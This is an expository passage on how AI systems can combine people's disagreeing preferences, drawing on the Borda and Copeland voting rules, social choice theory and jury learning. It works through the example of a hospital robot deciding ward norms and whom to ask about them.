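When the people really do disagree, the method in effect holds an election. Under ideal conditions, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, it ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does, a voting method named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative:

Borda(y) = average of P(y preferred to y′) over the alternatives y′.

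Suppose staff rank three policies for the trolleys.

| Policy | 60 staff rank it | 40 staff rank it | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the room | First | Last | 0.6 |
| Use it only when empty | Second | First | 0.7 |
| Never use it | Last | Second | 0.2 |

The compromise wins, although 60 of the 100 would rather always use the room. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours options that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. That result is sensible here, but it depends on how developers count the comparisons. Many first reduce each comparison to its majority winner. This produces a different voting method, the Copeland rule, which counts how many comparisons each option wins. "Always" wins both of its comparisons and becomes the policy.

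The Borda result also depends on how many versions of each option are on the list. Suppose the list has four almost identical versions of the compromise, and staff split evenly between any two of them. Each version then scores (0.4 + 3 × 0.5 + 1) / 5 = 0.58, while "always" still scores 0.6 and now wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about trolleys. This is a practical problem because language models readily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

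Halpern and colleagues also discuss methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, that work directly from the comparisons without first scoring each option. In the trolley example, such a method would choose "always" no matter how many versions of the compromise there were, because "always" beats each of them. It would avoid the problem with paraphrases but would again let the majority overrule the 40.

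In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose among such rules deliberately. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual judgments into a collective decision. In one of their examples, three people rate a response from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the first person reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her honest rating. The median would stay at 6, so under that rule she gains nothing by exaggerating.

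For norms, this protection has a drawback, because a rule that ignores exaggerated objections also ignores severe ones. The median would still be 6 if her honest rating were 0 because her own father was dying in the relatives' room. The robot cannot tell the two kinds of objection apart from an overall rating, but asking who would be affected might let it do so.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that when a disagreement is real, it sometimes makes sense to stop looking for a single answer. A group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up and go to two, and different communities could similarly have different AI systems. The robot can follow separate rules for day and night, but not in a corridor that both groups use at once. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that someone could remove inconvenient opinions by "correcting" supposed errors in people's answers. The robot would remove opinions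 by accident if it dismissed the night staff's 34 objections as noise.

### A jury of predicted people

Jury learning, the method of Gordon and colleagues, makes the choice of respondents explicit. They used 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their race, gender and politics. The program learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of system that predicts which films a customer will like.

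A designer then describes who should fill the twelve jury seats, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. The designer can also vary the jury by case, giving women more seats when a comment is about women. In a hospital, patients might fill most of the seats for a question about charts, and relatives might fill most of them for a question about trolleys.

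The program's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard program that gives one prediction for everybody. A version given people's groups but not their individual identities was off by 0.81. Group membership explained some of the disagreement, but much of it was between people in the same groups. A robot that applied one night nurse's answer to all the night nurses would miss this disagreement, as would one that averaged answers across the whole hospital.

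Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of those juries. The juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had among the original raters, and changed 13.6 per cent of the program's verdicts on average. The verdicts that changed were on the more divisive comments. This is good evidence that the choice of respondents affects decisions, but the study had no independent standard for judging whether the new verdicts were better.

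The program can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. If each juror gives their shift's average answer, a jury of six day staff and six night staff is 52.5 per cent "yes" about the trolleys, and a jury of five day staff and seven night staff is 46 per cent "yes". When changing one seat reverses the verdict, the robot's designer should admit that the verdict depends on how someone divided the seats between the shifts.

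Gordon and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. A designer who chooses racist jurors will get racist verdicts, and a company could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. The predicted jurors also never talk to each other, so they can't persuade one another as real jurors do. The method would also be hard to use in practice, because everyone in the dataset had rated at least 20 comments, and few nurses would answer 20 questions from a robot. A newer language model than the one available in 2022 could probably predict a nurse well from fewer answers, but that wouldn't settle who should be on the jury. The theory that Halpern and colleagues survey doesn't settle it either, since it mostly concerns what to do with people's comparisons after collecting them.

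### Choosing whom to ask next

A robot that can ask only one question has to choose one person to ask rather than a group. Conitzer and colleagues cite 2023 work by Freedman and others among criticisms that the usual training methods don't account enough for differences between people. If those differences affect how informative people's answers are, the robot can calculate the value of information separately for each person it could ask.

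In the original trolley example, asking a nurse was worth 0.26. Suppose the hospital chaplain, who spends her days with the families, is as likely as the nurse to say "yes" if the norm is authority-contingent, but says "yes" only 2 per cent of the time if it is authority-independent. Asking her is worth 0.56 − 0.06 = 0.50. The robot should ask the chaplain unless interrupting her is worse than interrupting the nurse by at least 0.24.

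It is hard to find out how reliable each person is. The robot could compare past answers with what people actually objected to, but rules rarely change, so it would have few cases. If it measured reliability by agreement with the majority instead, a night nurse in the hospital with two shifts would agree only 15 per cent of the time, and the robot would rate her among its worst informants. If it then stopped asking people like her, its records would become more unanimous even though opinion in the hospital had not changed.

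This method also suits questions that ask someone for information, but not those that ask for their decision. The chaplain knows a lot about what families would mind, and someone better informed could replace her. But when the robot asks a patient whether it may read her results aloud, it needs the patient's decision, which nobody else can make for her, however well informed they are.

### Five claims to be heard

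The people an act affects have an obvious claim to have their answers count, because they bear the harm and are often the only ones who can consent to it. Conitzer and colleagues also start from everyone an AI system will affect. In Gordon and colleagues' study, ten of the moderators said they had given priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. The main objection is that people disagree about whom an act affects. The Hindus in Bhubaneswar would have named the dead father as someone affected, and nobody can interview him. Other affected people, such as small children, need somebody to speak for them, and the robot has to decide who.

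Members of the community where the robot works have a different claim to having their answers count. A norm exists only if a community upholds it, so the community's members are the best source on what the norm is, and they will be the ones who object when the robot breaks it. But some members have more power than others, and a community can uphold norms at the expense of outsiders. On a ward, the staff are permanent and patients leave after a few days, so a robot that learned from whoever was around longest would mostly learn what suits the staff.

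The quickest way to learn about an authority-contingent norm is to ask whoever is entitled to change it. The manager can settle the question of the north staircase in one sentence, so there is no need to survey 100 nurses. But this works only once the robot knows that the norm depends on her. If it asks her whether her permission would be enough to allow reading charts aloud, it lets her judge the limits of her own authority.

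People with relevant knowledge can correct mistakes that everybody else shares. An infection specialist may know that trolley wheels carry bacteria into a room where families eat. Conitzer and colleagues point out that giving experienced people more weight breaks the democratic principle that all votes count equally, but they leave open whether that principle should apply to AI. One objection to giving experts more weight is that knowing the consequences doesn't settle how much they matter. The specialist can estimate the risk of infection, but she is no better placed than others to judge whether it is worth taking to save a porter five minutes. People may also disagree about who the experts are on some questions, such as what happens to a father's soul.

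A representative sample of the public is the best protection against a ward that has drifted into bad habits, because most people in the sample have no stake in the ward's routines. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, which are groups of ordinary people chosen to reflect the whole population. But the public knows little about any particular ward and can outvote the few people who are seriously affected. If the Americans near the University of Chicago had been the majority in such a sample, they would have approved the haircut and the chicken on behalf of a family for whom both were terrible.

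The robot can put different questions to different people, since no single group can answer them all. Community members can say whether they object now and whether they would still object after a rule change. The people affected can say what would hurt them and whether they consent. Specialists can check beliefs about consequences. The manager can then decide the matters that remain within her authority, and a public body could set limits on what any manager may permit.

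Where the groups still conflict and can't have separate rules, the robot should compare how much each stands to gain or lose. Suppose saving an hour of walking is worth 1 point to the hospital for each family the robot passes, and each family that minds loses 10 points. The short cut is then worth taking only if more than 90 per cent of families wouldn't mind, so a 60 per cent majority is not enough.

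### Unanimous and wrong

All these methods measure what people think, and people can be wrong. The moral/conventional task tests whether a judgment is moral as opposed to non-moral, not whether it is moral as opposed to immoral. The encyclopedia takes this distinction from the philosopher William Frankena. According to the encyclopedia, researchers sometimes forget the distinction and write as if they had shown a judgment to be true when they have only shown that it is moral in kind.

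Suppose everyone on a ward agrees that staff should hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient if her family asks them to. They say that telling her would be wrong even if a manager allowed it, and that it would be just as wrong in any other hospital. These answers fit the moral pattern. But the patient may have a right to know, and the only evidence the answers provide against this is that many people don't believe it.

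Agreement among many people doesn't show that they are right. Conitzer and colleagues mention research on voting as a way to settle questions of fact, and its basic result favours large groups when each person is more likely to be right than wrong. If 101 people judge independently and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if that probability is 0.4, the majority is wrong just as often. Both surveys would typically show a split of about 60 to 40, so one couldn't tell from the figures which kind of survey it was. People who grew up with the same norm also don't judge independently, so even complete agreement may reflect one belief that they all learned from the same source.

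A robot can still find reasons to distrust a unanimous answer. On this ward, it may have asked only staff and relatives and never a patient. Staff may also believe that bad news shortens patients' lives, which a specialist could check. Resolving both issues would not settle whether the norm is right or wrong. To decide that, people have to weigh the patient's claim to be told against the family's wish to protect her, rather than count opinions.

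Because of this limit, the robot should record that all 30 people asked think no authority could permit telling her, not that telling her is wrong. If the patient then asks what her chart says, the robot shouldn't treat the survey as permission to lie. It can say that it isn't able to discuss the diagnosis, then fetch a doctor and tell the doctor that she asked.
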